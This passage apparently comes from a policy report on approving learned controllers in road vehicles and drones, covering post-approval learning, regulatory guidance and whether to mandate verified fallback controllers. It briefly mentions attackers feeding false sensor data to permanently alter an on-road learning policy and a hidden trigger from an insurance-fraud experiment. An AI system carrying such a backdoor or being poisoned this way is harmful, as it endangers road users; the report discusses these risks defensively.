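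Safety and security requirements can also conflict. Stopping is often the safe response to a fault, but if a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it at will. Security engineers want to install a patch within days, but safety engineers want to test the changed software first.

### Learning after approval

None of the rules described here gives general permission for a policy to keep changing itself in service. The UN forum's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that AI systems be validated before deployment and that updates should not significantly modify a certified function without renewed certification. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records the view that each new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval under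 UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates.

A manufacturer can still collect data from its cars, train a new policy, freeze it, test it and seek approval for the new version. The difficulty arises when cars adjust their own policies on the road, because each car could end up with different software that the authority hasn't examined. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a delegate had already raised learning in individual vehicles as an open regulatory issue before May 2021. The word "significantly" in the 2024 guidance may leave room for small adjustments, but it doesn't set a limit on their size.

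The AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale, but it requires developers to control the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. For vehicles and aircraft, this requirement takes effect only through each sector's own rules.

Letting a policy learn on the road is a security risk. Its rewards come from real sensors, so an attacker could use false measurements to change its behaviour permanently. Freezing the policy prevents this, but any known weakness then remains until the next approved update.

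### Whether to require a verified fallback

Regulators could go further and require every learned controller to have a simpler, verified controller as a fallback. This would make the safety case much easier to write, because the developer would no longer have to show that the learned controller behaves well in every situation. Engineers could also update the learned controller without repeating all the work on the fallback. The fallback could also protect against hidden triggers like the one in the insurance-fraud experiment.

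Imrie and colleagues say that if errors persist at deployment, they might add a component that overrides the policy with an action known to be safe. China's new standard requires some automated vehicles to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when the human fails to take over. This requirement specifies what the vehicle must achieve, and a manufacturer could presumably use learned software to achieve it.

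The main argument against requiring a fallback is that it would make the same mistake if it used the same false data. It would then add cost and perhaps false confidence. An attacker might also trigger the fallback on purpose.

Switching to the fallback controller can itself be dangerous. Suppose a platoon follower at 25 metres per second switches from a headway of 0.6 seconds to ordinary ACC with a headway of 1.2 seconds. With a standstill distance of 2 metres, the desired gap grows from 17 to 32 metres. If the follower drops back at 2 metres per second relative to the leader, this takes 7.5 seconds, during which the fallback operates at gaps shorter than it was designed to hold. A proof that the fallback is safe at 32 metres doesn't cover this transition.

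A requirement might also favour the wrong safeguard. Zongo and Wei tested two filters in drone simulations, and a rule permitting only verified components would have allowed only the less effective one, which barely helped.

On balance, the case for a mandatory fallback is good where the vehicle can retreat safely using an independent sensor. For example, a lorry receiving suspect radio messages can use its own radar to increase its following distance. The case is weaker for a drone with no reliable position, because landing where it is may endanger people below. A useful rule would require the developer to test the fallback starting when the vehicle switches to it, with the same false data that made the switch necessary.
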